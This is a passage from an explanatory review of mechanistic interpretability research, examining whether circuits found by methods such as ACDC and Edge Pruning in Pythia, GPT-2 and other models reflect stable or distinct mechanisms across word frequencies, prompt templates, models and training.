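In Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 percentage points, an efficiency of 97%. The lowest figure was 81%, in Pythia-70M.

The researchers describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. But in every model, the gain on the edges' own band equals the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit, and they report elsewhere that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added all of a circuit's edges outside the strict core, including many that other bands share, which makes the high transfer less surprising. The accuracies in the table above are for whole circuits, so they do not have this problem.

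### Could the tests have missed a real difference?

The researchers also swapped internal states between bands. They ran the model on one prompt but replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt with a different answer. In models above 70M, the output switched to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time at the most effective layer. This rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same band and pairs from different bands.

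This shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words. It is weaker evidence of how the model finds the answer, because the most effective layer was the last one in two of these four models and a late one in the others. The test would also succeed if the model used two different routes that ended in the same representation.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the main tests can detect different computations. The researchers trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After one cue, the model must copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it must ignore the prompt's earlier content and answer from a table it memorised in training. Six models learned both rules and passed a separate check that copying relied on attention heads and recall from the table relied on MLPs.

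In these six models, circuits from repeated searches on the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, and the efficiency of transfer to each other's prompts was about zero (−0.056). The method can therefore detect two nearly separate mechanisms, but this control does not show whether the method would detect a partial difference in an ordinary language model.

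The study could also have missed small effects. An own-band advantage had to be at least 1.3–2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, to have an 80% chance of being detected. The study did find an advantage of 1.6–2.9 points in all five models, but the researchers attribute it to resample ablation because it disappeared with zero ablation and was not statistically significant with mean ablation.

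Neither result is strong evidence against a real advantage. With zeros, the three largest models could barely do the task, which left little room for a difference in accuracy. With averages, the estimated advantage in those models rose to 5–7 points but varied too much to be significant. Some specialisation by frequency therefore remains possible. ACDC also keeps or removes each edge at all token positions at once, so it can't show whether two bands use the same edge at different positions.

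The model's prediction stabilises 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common ones. Processing can therefore differ without requiring a different set of edges.

The agreement study gave results similar to those for the copying task. Across three matched bands, circuits were at most 1.9 points more accurate on their own band, and the edges found in most conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. For copying, circuits found with EAP-IG were at most 4.6 points more accurate on their own band, and the direction of the difference varied with the model and circuit size.

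### Keeping edges or whole components

A researcher will miss much of this variation if they test a circuit by keeping every outgoing edge of each component it uses. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept just the strict core's own edges in Pythia-1.4B, its accuracy was about 12%. Keeping all the outgoing edges of the same components raised this by 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the increase was 22 points.

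An incomplete list of edges can therefore look like a nearly perfect circuit. However, the 85 points apply to the strict core, not to the circuits that ACDC returned. In models above 70M parameters, those circuits already averaged at least 88% with only their own edges, so the looser test could add at most about 12 points to those averages.

### Searching for circuits that differ

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits in GPT-2 small. Their method learns which edges to keep, sets the signals on all other edges to zero, and penalises reusing edges from earlier circuits. They call the results "sheaves", circuits that must work without signals from the rest of the model.

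Two circuits for IOI, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. After 20 searches, only 11 edges were common to all the circuits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active in the model during normal use. But when they removed the first circuit, the rest of the model scored 46%, about the same as guessing between the names, even though it still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges. Either the 96 missing edges are vital to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is removed. Neither possibility is consistent with two independent mechanisms working at the same time.

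The circuits also share a common core, despite their small overlap. By themselves, the 11 shared edges ranked the names correctly on more than 90% of prompts. Chen and colleagues then reduced them to three edges that scored 86.7%. These carry the word embeddings to the first MLP, its output to the value input of head 10.7, and that head's output to the logits.

Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it lowers the score of the names it attends to. In the three-edge circuit, its queries and keys receive no information from the prompt, so it presumably attends to every position about equally. The giver's name occurs twice and the recipient's once, so the head would lower the giver's score more, leaving the recipient with the higher score. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to the recipient and so lowers the score of the right answer. If this explanation is right, the circuit does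 the task differently from the model.

The researchers argue that even these three edges are dispensable. When they banned these edges, the search found no IOI circuit that scored above 80%, but it found good circuits for ABBA and BABA prompts separately. However, a circuit tested on only one name order could succeed by always choosing the name in the same position, without identifying the indirect object.

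A lenient score also makes it easier to find different circuits, because a circuit that only has to rank two names is less constrained. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between any two IOI circuits was 0.34. It fell to 0.064 when they rewarded only the right answer.

They also prove that different circuits with the same behaviour must exist under certain assumptions, mainly that the effects of edges approximately add up. If three edges contribute 3, 2 and 1 to the margin between the names, then keeping only the first gives the same margin as keeping the other two. With thousands of edges, there are so many possible subsets that many such matches are unavoidable. But two subsets can be equivalent without the model using them as separate mechanisms.

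### Stable algorithms and shared directions

A circuit description that ignores exact edges may be more stable. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model could still do IOI.

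To check whether the algorithm had changed, they measured each of the three steps that lead from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the answer in the known IOI circuit. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected heads by the effect of ablating every component that could influence that step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. The ratios stayed fairly steady as individual heads changed roles, and were also high in larger models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

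These ratios do not rule out other mechanisms. A value of 50% means that the expected heads account for only half of the measured effect, and the test covers only steps from the known algorithm. Some details also differed between models; for example, Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads. All the models come from one family and were trained on the same data, which may make them more alike than language models in general.

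Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, compares directions in the models' activity instead of components. The method takes the activations H at one layer for many prompts, together with the gradients J of the task score with respect to those activations. It then computes the singular value decomposition

HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

and keeps the directions that both vary strongly across prompts and strongly affect the score. These directions form a "core", which one can test for sufficiency and necessity as one would a circuit.

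Schiffman trained three small transformers on the same four-state random process. Compared directly, their weights had almost nothing in common, and their three-dimensional cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions. But after a change of coordinates, the cores' activity had a correlation of about 0.99.

A single direction was necessary and sufficient for subject–verb agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 small to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reversing the activity along this direction made the models prefer the wrong verb form. Correlations between model families ranged from 0.62 to 0.94.

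In IOI, a core at the last word was sufficient but not necessary, so Schiffman added another at the giver's second mention. Keeping only the two cores, which had 16 to 143 dimensions in total, preserved almost perfect performance, while removing both brought it close to chance. A linear map between the two cores in one model, translated into another model's coordinates, predicted on average 60% of how the last-word core responded to a change at the earlier word, compared with 77% for the other model's own map.

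These results show that different models represent similar information and pass it on in similar ways, but not that they compute it with the same heads. Two different sets of edges could both determine whether a subject is plural and write the result along the same direction.

Finding the same whole components in two circuits is weaker evidence that they share a mechanism. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study of five language models, found that circuits made of whole components were consistent across examples of the same task. But ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit, because the circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

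### Why the template results can still be right

The copying study changed which words appeared but not their arrangement, so it does not contradict the evidence that different templates can trigger different circuits. Its results also match those of Rai and colleagues on copying, where circuits found on one variant always worked on the others.

Low edge overlap alone is weak evidence for different computations, and it would have been misleading here. Pythia-1.4B's circuits for different frequency bands had an average overlap of 0.37 and mostly transferred, while the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions in the study by Rai and colleagues had a median overlap of 0.45. The models and circuit sizes differ, so these numbers are not strictly comparable.

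Failed transfer is stronger evidence, but a failure in one direction can mean only that one circuit is smaller or less complete. This may have happened with rare and common words. Failure in both directions is harder to explain that way, especially when the circuits are the same size, as they were in that study.

Some of the most striking template results have not yet met this standard. Wu and colleagues found nearly separate circuits on agreement templates, but the only evidence that the difference matters is a single patch that did not work as intended. The two groups of templates might use separate edges to set the same grammatical direction that Schiffman found in GPT-2 small.

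For IOI, Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that Franco and colleagues did not test whether the circuit for each name order also works on the other. The partly opposite signals that reach head 9.9 do not necessarily mean different algorithms, because the S-inhibition heads mostly send a pointer to the giver's position. If that pointer encodes "first" or "second", it must change when the names swap places, even if the model follows the same rule for both orders.
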